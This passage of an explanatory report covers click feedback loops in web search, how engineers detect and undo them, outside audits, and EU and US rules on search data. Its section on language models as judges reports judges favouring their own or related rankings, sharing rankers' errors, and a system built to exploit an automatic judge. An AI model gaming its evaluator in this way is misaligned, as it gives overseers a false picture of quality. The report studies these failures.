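where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two click rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.54 and 0.36, this comes to about 116 searches in each order.

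If the engine swaps the pages in only 1% of searches, engineers need about 11,600 searches for this query to collect 116 swapped results. If they use all the searches that show the usual order, they need only about 61 swapped results, or 6,100 searches in total, because that much larger group gives a precise estimate of A's click rate.

A query searched 100 times a day reaches 11,600 searches in under four months. One searched ten times a week takes 22 years, and by then both pages will probably be gone. The example also uses an unusually large difference. If B's relevance were 0.44 instead of 0.6, its click rate in the top position would be 39.6%, and the test would need about 2,840 searches in each order, or 284,000 in total at 1% exploration. Swapping the pages more often shortens the wait, but more people see the engine's second choice first.

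Engineers can pool rare queries by swapping the top two results for thousands of them and averaging the difference. The average can show that the engine tends to put the wrong page first, but not for which queries. Engineers also need to be careful when testing many popular queries separately, because if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, 10,000 tests of equally good pages will wrongly flag about 500 pairs. They can use a stricter threshold or repeat the test for flagged pairs, but both require more searches.

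A swap test can reveal a page that leads only because of its position, but not one that deceives its readers.

### Looking for an unknown loop

Swaps test for a loop that engineers already suspect, while *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for detecting loops nobody has thought of. In its example, a model predicts whether a search result is news. The engine features the results that the model predicts are news, which leads people to click them more, and those clicks then count as further evidence that the results are news.

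The method adds a small random amount to each prediction before anyone uses it, then checks whether later predictions depend on that amount. Because the amount is random, it can affect later predictions only through a feedback loop. If engineers raise a random half of the scores by 0.1 and lower the other half by 0.1, and the raised group's next scores are on average 0.05 higher than the lowered group's, the strength of the loop is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. This number plays the same role as $g$ in the previous section.

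The uncertainty of this estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\text{natural variation in scores}}{\text{size of added noise} \times \sqrt{n}}.$$

With natural variation of 0.5 and added noise of 0.1, the typical error in the estimated strength of the feedback loop is 0.016 for 100,000 predictions, so a strength of 0.25 would be easy to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 predictions, the error is 0.16, and an estimate of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Engineers can make the estimate more precise by accounting for each page's previous score, which explains much of the natural variation.

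*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that other teams must use only the scores with noise added. If another system could read the original scores, it might cause feedback that the noise wouldn't reveal. The paper also assumes that feedback depends only on the latest prediction, which fits a quick loop better than one that works through 13 months of clicks.

In the published test, Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to records from a model in use at a search engine, and their method recovered it fairly well. They did not observe a real feedback loop. The engineers wanted an early warning because they were about to connect the model to other systems. Even on a live engine, the method would measure only how strongly predictions feed back, so people would still have to judge whether the results were getting worse.

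### Concentration and turnover

Engineers can also watch how the results change as a whole. One measure of concentration is the effective number of sites,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is site $i$'s share of clicks or appearances. If ten sites each have 10%, the effective number is 10. If one site rises to 46% and the other nine fall to 6% each, there are still ten sites but the effective number is only about 4.

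Turnover is the share of results that are new since an earlier date. If three of today's top ten results for a query weren't there last month, its turnover is 30%. Low turnover is normal for a query about the address of the White House, but suspicious for a subject on which people keep publishing better pages. High turnover may reflect the news, or an unstable correction that makes two pages keep changing places.

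Engineers need to break both measures down by topic and language, because averages hide changes in small groups. Suppose the effective number of sites falls from 10 to 4 for a language with 2% of searches, and stays at 10 for all the others. The average, weighted by searches, falls only from 10 to 9.88. Engineers who track only the average will probably ignore the change, even though people who search in that language now get most of their results from a few sites.

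Neither measure identifies the cause. A site may gain because it is excellent, because its competitors closed or because an early lead brought in more clicks. Both measures are easy to calculate for every topic and language, so they are best used to choose where to run swap tests or collect new ratings.

### Language models as raters

Language models could make it affordable to grade results for thousands of topics. Microsoft has reportedly used them at Bing since late 2022, alongside expert human raters. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes how Microsoft chose the instructions for its model by comparing the model's grades with feedback from real searchers. The model matched that feedback substantially better than outside human judges did. Trained raters still regularly check its grades.

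But many ranking systems now contain language models too, so a language model used as a rater may make the same mistakes as the ranking. Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on two sets of queries whose results people had graded. They compared ranking systems that use language models with artificial rankings made from the human grades. The table gives nDCG for the top ten results on the 2019 queries.

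| Ranking | Graded by humans | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which mainly counts matching words | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash comparing pairs of passages | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| The same candidates sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The artificial ranking scored far above the language models with human grades but below them with Gemini's. The researchers had built that ranking from the human grades, so it was bound to win when those grades were used, and its win doesn't show that people are better judges. The reversal does show that the language models agreed with each other more than with people, which is a problem if people are right.

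The Gemini judge also sometimes missed small differences in quality. Balog and colleagues made six artificial rankings of decreasing quality, which form 15 pairs. Human grades showed a statistically significant difference in every pair, but Gemini ordered only 12 correctly for the 2019 queries and 14 for the 2020 queries. A gradual decline may consist of such small differences.

Ranking models do no better as judges. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used models designed to reorder search results as judges, and found that they scored their own rankings highest, followed by those of related models. Someone who knows how the judge works can also exploit it. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes an experiment in which Clarke and Dietz built a system that used the same approach as an automatic judge. The system ranked 5th in the automatic evaluation but 28th when people graded the results,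 according to Balog and colleagues.

Language-model judges don't necessarily favour machine-written text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't give the new versions higher grades. Other researchers have found that some retrievers do favour machine-written text, but this test covered only one rewriting model and one judge from the same family.

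Errors shared by a ranking and its judge could hide drift. Suppose a ranking has wrongly put 1,000 bad pages on top. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the ranking's and it misses 10% of bad pages, it will approve 100 of these. If it shares half of the ranking's mistakes and misses 10% of the rest, it will approve 550. When engineers then train the ranking on the judge's grades, the two will agree even more, and the score will rise whether or not the results improve.

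Human raters therefore have to check pages that rank high and also get good scores from the judge. If they look only at cases where the ranking and the judge disagree, they will miss the mistakes that both make.

### Finding the cause

Once engineers know that a result is wrong, they have to find out which part of the system caused it. In the January 2025 call, according to notes that the US Department of Justice published as a trial exhibit, Nayak demonstrated a debugging window that lists each page's final score and its score for each main signal. Engineers can select two results and see where they differ. If last year's marathon map outscores this year's by 0.8 points overall and by 0.9 points on clicks, the click signal is the obvious place to look.

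Nayak also described an early signal that divided clicks on a link by the number of times the engine had shown it. For "currency conversion", the first result might be reasonable but no better than the second, and the signal would have reinforced their order. An engineer modified the signal to account for position. Google also retires signals when better ones become available or when changes on the internet make them less useful.

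Even a company with thousands of raters can learn about a serious failure from outsiders. Nayak's example is a report that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. Google then worked to put reliable pages first. The notes don't link the denier's high ranking to clicks.

HJ Kim, another Google engineer, argued for signals that people can adjust by hand. The US Department of Justice also published notes of a call with Kim in February 2025. According to the notes, engineers can adjust almost all of Google's signals this way, though RankBrain and DeepRank are exceptions. For most signals, engineers fit a curve to data such as clicks and raters' grades, then choose the thresholds at which the signal takes effect. Kim said they do this so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". An engineer who finds that clicks have too much influence on rare queries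 can change that part of the curve without changing the rest.

Kim contrasted this with Microsoft, which he said builds complex learned systems that are hard to repair, and he thought deep learning had made the problem worse. This is one company's view of a competitor, and the notes contain no reply from Microsoft. Kim was also speaking during a lawsuit in which Google argued that its signals came from valuable work and that competitors could copy them if they got its data.

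His argument is still plausible for repairs, but a signal that is easy to understand can still drift. A table of clicks is a very simple signal, and it can keep A above B indefinitely. Google is also trying to make its learned systems easier to inspect. Kim described a version of DeepRank that splits a language model's signals into components, which engineers could adjust when the model goes wrong.

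### Undoing the change

If a new model suddenly causes problems, engineers can roll back to the previous version. Drift is harder to undo this way because it has no clear starting date. A version from before the drift began may also lack months of useful learning and deliberate improvements. If the log still contains the misleading clicks, the restored system can learn the same mistake again at its next update.

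The two-page example shows how long this danger can last. Suppose the engine ranks by clicks over the past 13 months, with the same number of searches each month, and A has been on top throughout. Engineers discover the mistake and put B on top by hand. For every 100 searches a month, the totals after $m$ months are

$$A: 36(13-m)+18m, \qquad B: 27(13-m)+54m.$$

B overtakes A only after the manual correction has been in place for more than 2.6 months. If engineers remove it after two months, the totals are 432 for A and 405 for B, and A immediately returns to the top. After three months, the totals are 414 for A and 432 for B, so B can stay at the top without the correction.

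Engineers could discard the old clicks instead. If the table were empty and B were on top, B would immediately get more clicks and keep its place. But deleting 13 months of data for every query would also remove what the engine has learned about spring searches for the marathon. Deleting only the affected records is better, if engineers can identify them. They can also keep the records and correct them for position, or give more weight to searches where the engine showed the pages in a different order.

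A trained model needs more than a clean log, because its weights still reflect the old clicks. Engineers have to retrain it on the corrected data and, if it represents pages as lists of numbers, recalculate those lists for the index. Amendola, Mallia and Perego (2026), in *Embedding Surgery*, argue that this is too slow and expensive for correcting individual errors. They propose changing the stored numbers of only the misplaced pages, by as little as possible:

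$$\min \sum_i \lVert\Delta d_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q\cdot(d_r+\Delta d_r) \ge q\cdot(d_n+\Delta d_n)+\epsilon.$$

Here $q$ is the query's list of numbers, $d_r$ is the list for the page that should rank higher, $d_n$ is the list for the page that should rank lower, and $\epsilon$ is the required gap between their scores. If last year's marathon map scores 0.80, this year's scores 0.74, and the required gap is 0.02, the smallest correction lowers the old map to 0.76 and raises the new one to 0.78.

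In tests on standard collections, the method improved nDCG by as much as 60.64% when human grades supplied the right order. So it can make a correction, but someone still has to notice that one is needed. The corrections also spread to queries with similar meanings, which helps if those queries have the same problem, but someone looking for the history of the marathon route may want the old map. Engineers will overwrite the correction when they next recalculate the index with a new model, so they also need to fix the data that model learns from.

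## What outsiders can check and what the law requires

Google's engineers can swap two results, keep a frozen copy of the ranking or open a debugging window. Researchers outside the company mostly see only results pages. If a page rises from eighth place to second overnight, the engine may have learned from clicks, an engineer may have changed something, the page may have improved, or what people want may have changed. Google counted 4,781 launches in 2023, about 13 a day, so almost any change in the results will come soon after a deliberate change to the engine.

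### Three kinds of audit

The simplest audit uses scripted searches. A program sends the same queries from the same place at regular times, without an account or a search history, and saves the results. This keeps the auditor's behaviour constant but not other users', so their interest in the marathon in April can still change the results.

Auditors can partly rule out changes on the web by saving copies of the pages and running the same queries on several engines. If a page's text stays the same and the page rises only on Google, the cause is probably inside Google. But new links to the page may count for more at Google than elsewhere, and engines can learn from each other, as Google's test of Bing showed. Deliberate updates are harder to rule out. Google announces the largest ones, so auditors can compare results before and after those dates, but they have no dates for most of the others.

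In the second kind of audit, volunteers donate their browsing data, as in the study that found people choosing more partisan news than Google had shown them. Donated data include real queries and clicks, so researchers can see when the volunteers start searching for different things. But they can't track the rankings for many individual queries. The 900 Americans in Pew's study made about 91,000 visits to Google results pages in a month. If one search in a million is for "boston marathon route", someone in a panel of that size would search for it about once every 11 months.

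Outsiders can measure position bias without Google's help by using a browser extension to rearrange the results that volunteers see. They can't easily test whether Google learns from the new clicks, because a few hundred people add too little to Google's click log.

The third kind of audit uses data supplied by the company. It is the only kind that could separate all four causes, but companies rarely volunteer the data. An auditor can see changes in demand directly in a query log. To separate learning from deliberate updates, the auditor would also need to know which version of the ranking handled each search, when engineers retrained it and what else they launched. The best evidence would be a comparison with a holdback that received the deliberate improvements but stopped learning.

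### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran a widely discussed scripted audit, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024). For a year, they tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries, such as searches for the best headphones, on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected Google's results through Startpage, which passes on queries without identifying the user.

The researchers looked for affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something. Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, but most of the results the search engines returned did. Pages near the top tended to have more affiliate links, more signs of search engine optimisation and simpler text than pages further down.

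For comparison, the researchers ran the queries through a basic search system on ClueWeb22, a large collection of web pages gathered in 2022. It returned fewer heavily optimised pages than the commercial engines did. The number of such pages on the web therefore doesn't fully explain the results. The way commercial engines rank pages, or the way publishers target those rankings, also contributes. But a fixed collection from 2022 can't show how the web changed over the following year.

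Google's updates noticeably reduced affiliate spam, but mostly for a short time. The spam could have returned because people kept clicking the pages Google had pushed down, and the search engine learned from those clicks. Publishers could also have adapted, or Google could have softened its updates.

An auditor with the saved results could test the first two explanations by checking which pages came back. Suppose affiliate pages fall from 40% of the results to 30% after an update and return to 38% two months later. If most of the returning pages are on new websites, publishers have probably adapted. If the same pages return with the same text, learning from users becomes a more plausible explanation, though Google could still have reversed the update itself. The audit recorded no clicks from ordinary users, so it can't show that learning caused any of the changes.

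The study found somewhat less affiliate spam in Google's results at the end of the year than at the start, but the quality of the text declined on all three engines. The press often presented these mixed findings as proof that Google was getting worse. A Google spokesperson replied that the study covered only product reviews and didn't reflect overall search quality, and pointed out that it had found Google improving and doing better than its competitors. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why affiliate pages were so common near the top of the results.

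In March 2024 Google announced new spam policies and a large ranking update in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*. It expected these changes, together with earlier work, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and later raised the figure to 45%. Google measured this itself, and the figure covers far more than product reviews, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the pattern in the 7,392 queries went away. They would have to run those queries again.

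### What Europe requires of very large search engines

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules have applied to Google Search and Bing since 2023. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines covered, making it the first AI chatbot included. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

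The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine first argued in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to get web access, that it would fit this definition (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The Commission now calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

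At least once a year, each company has to assess the systemic risks of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and people's wellbeing. The assessment has to consider how the company's algorithms affect these risks, and whether people are manipulating the service, for example with automated traffic. The company then has to reduce the risks it finds, and one measure the law suggests is testing and adapting its algorithms.

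The DSA applies to a feedback loop if it contributes to one of the listed risks, but it doesn't require companies to look for drift in general. If clicks kept a false cancer cure at the top of the results, the company would have to treat this as a risk to public health. The DSA probably wouldn't cover a loop that kept a harmless but irrelevant video at the top for people looking for a piano tuner.

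Every year, an independent auditor paid by the company checks whether the company has met its duties. The auditor can ask for internal data and explanations, so the audit can go much deeper than scripted searches. But a company can pass the audit while its ranking drifts, because the auditor judges whether it complied with the law, not whether page B should rank above page A. The company must publish its risk assessment and the audit report, but it may leave out confidential information.

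The duty to give researchers access to internal data is the most useful one for detecting drift. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can apply to a national regulator for this data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The procedure has operated since October 2025. A team studying health searches could request past rankings for a set of queries and the dates when engineers retrained or changed the system. Those records would solve the main problem with the product-review audit.

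The company can object if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. Researchers get access to data but can't order an experiment, so a company that has never kept a holdback has no comparison to give them. The DSA gives the Commission stronger powers, including the power to demand explanations of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it.

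### A rule about feedback loops that doesn't cover web search

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act deals with feedback loops by name. Developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

Ordinary web search isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Most other high-risk systems are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. A recruitment tool that ranks job applicants is on the list. If it learns from which profiles recruiters open, and recruiters mostly open the ones at the top, the article requires its developers to address the feedback loop. The article doesn't apply to the results a recruiter gets by searching for an applicant's name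 on Google, even if they influence the same decision.

Search engines instead fall under the DSA's rules on systemic risk. Those rules are broader because they apply to the whole service, but weaker because they let companies decide whether feedback loops are among their risks.

It is also unclear how Article 15(4) applies to a model that engineers retrain every month. The loop works much the same way whether a system updates itself continuously or engineers replace it with a version trained on last month's clicks. A developer could argue that each version is a new system that doesn't learn after its release, but accepting that argument would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

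No developer has to comply with the article yet. The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### Europe's order to share clicks

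Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), requires Google to share search data with its competitors. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified how. The aim is to increase competition. Google has more than 90% of the European search market and uses its users' behaviour to improve its results, which helps it keep those users. The Commission isn't trying to correct Google's rankings, and Google doesn't have to share its algorithms.

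Google had offered a dataset of search queries since March 2024, but almost nobody bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the European Commission's published reasoning, reports that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This threshold protected privacy but removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Competitors most need data on rare queries, because any engine can already handle common ones such as "facebook".

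| | Google's earlier dataset | Dataset under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a result | Average over a quarter | Position on the results page |
| What users did | Clicks | Clicks, views and other actions, with times given as ranges |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
| Main privacy rule | 30 users must have typed the same query | No rare terms or very long queries, and at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language |
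| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |

Competitors may use the data to interpret queries, suggest searches, decide which pages to index and rank results, including results that a chatbot retrieves to ground its answers. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. They must keep it separate from their other datasets and may not pass it on. Academic researchers who want to audit Google therefore can't get the data from a competitor and have to apply under the DSA.

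Much of the data on rare queries will still be missing. A misspelling as unusual as the one that first made Google suspicious of Bing would probably count as a rare term and be removed, although an unusual combination of common words can remain.

Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* explains that the Commission also lets Google link up to three related searches by the same person, for example when someone types a new query on the results page of the last one. A competitor could therefore learn that people who typed "lexis nexus" went on to type "lexis nexis", much as the Cornell library's search engine did.

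Each competitor must pass an independent audit before it receives the data, another within six months and one every year after that. Google gets less outside scrutiny. Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo said that nobody outside Google audits its filters or the costs it reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo stands to receive the data and has an interest in closer supervision of Google, but the concern is reasonable because a filter that removed too many queries would make the data less useful, and a competitor would have trouble noticing what was missing.

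The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says Google must start sharing in January 2027. In late September 2026, the company challenged the order at the EU's General Court and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime. CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* quotes a spokesperson as saying the order "risks serious harm to the privacy of European users". The Commission replies that its safeguards make users anonymous. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* points out that national data protection authorities could still disagree with the Commission, even if everyone follows the safeguards.

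To win a suspension, Google has to show that it has a credible case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighs the public interest in the order. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes that the EU courts have never suspended a DMA requirement. But the law firm thinks Google may have a better argument than ByteDance, whose earlier request failed, because Google can't take the data back if it wins later. In early November the court had given no date for a decision. Similar decisions took about three months, which would put this one close to the January deadline.

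### The American order

The American order, which comes from the monopoly case described earlier, is also meant to restore competition. It requires Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data and to supply them with search results for a time. It covers less than the European one, excluding user data that Google uses to train generative AI models for search (Cooper and Arnao, 2026, *Designing Europe’s Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era*). Google has to share query data "at least twice", and exactly how often depends on how useful the data remain after privacy protection. A competitor might therefore learn a lot about common searches but get little help with searches about recent news.

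The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google hadn't had to share anything, because a technical committee still had to work out the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies qualified, as MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported. That month Judge Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal because any sharing was still months away. Business Standard reports that the government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and that Google can then ask again for a pause.

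Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least to exclude generative AI companies from receiving data. According to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026), the technical committee told Mehta in November that Google could supply search results to these companies while preventing them from using the results for grounding. The European order, by contrast, lets chatbots use the shared data to improve the search systems they rely on for grounding. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

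### Could a competitor inherit Google's position bias?

A competitor that trains on Google's clicks can inherit Google's position bias. In the two-page example, a competitor that simply counts the clicks in Google's data will also rank A first, repeating Google's mistake without breaking the ban on systematically copying Google's results.

Because the European data include positions, the competitor can correct for them and put B first before Google does.

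Google's earlier dataset gave only average positions, which don't allow an accurate correction. A page with an average position of 2 may always have been second, where 45% of people look. Or it may have been first in two thirds of searches and fourth in the rest. In that case, if 20% of people look at the fourth position, about 67% of people on average would have looked at the page. The right corrections for the two cases differ by a factor of about 1.5.

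The competitor still has to estimate how often people look at each position on Google's results page, and it can't swap Google's results to find out. It can use intervention harvesting, which compares clicks on the same web page when it appeared in different positions. But without the exact times of the searches, it will have trouble making sure that only the position changed.

According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission's draft would have given competitors the size of each result, its distance from the top of the page and how much of the visible screen it took up. The Commission dropped these measurements from the final version because, in combination, they could help identify a person's device. The change protects users, but it also makes position bias harder to correct on pages where an AI Overview or another panel pushes the links down.

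Suppose a tall panel appears in half of the searches, and in those searches people look at the first link 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If the competitor knows the position of every link but not how much space the panel took up, and uses the ordinary examination probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 for every search, it will estimate A's relevance at 0.38 and B's at 0.37, and A will stay on top.

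Trust bias may also carry over, because the competitor will mistake part of people's trust in Google for relevance unless it measures the bias separately.

A competitor can check what it has learned from Google's click data by swapping results on its own page and seeing which ones its users click. This works best for common queries, where it needs Google's data least. For a rare query, it may have no clicks of its own for months. Its access to Google's data ends after five years at most, but a mistake learned from that data can last longer. Once a wrongly ranked result is at the top of the competitor's own page, position bias there can keep it in place without more data from Google.
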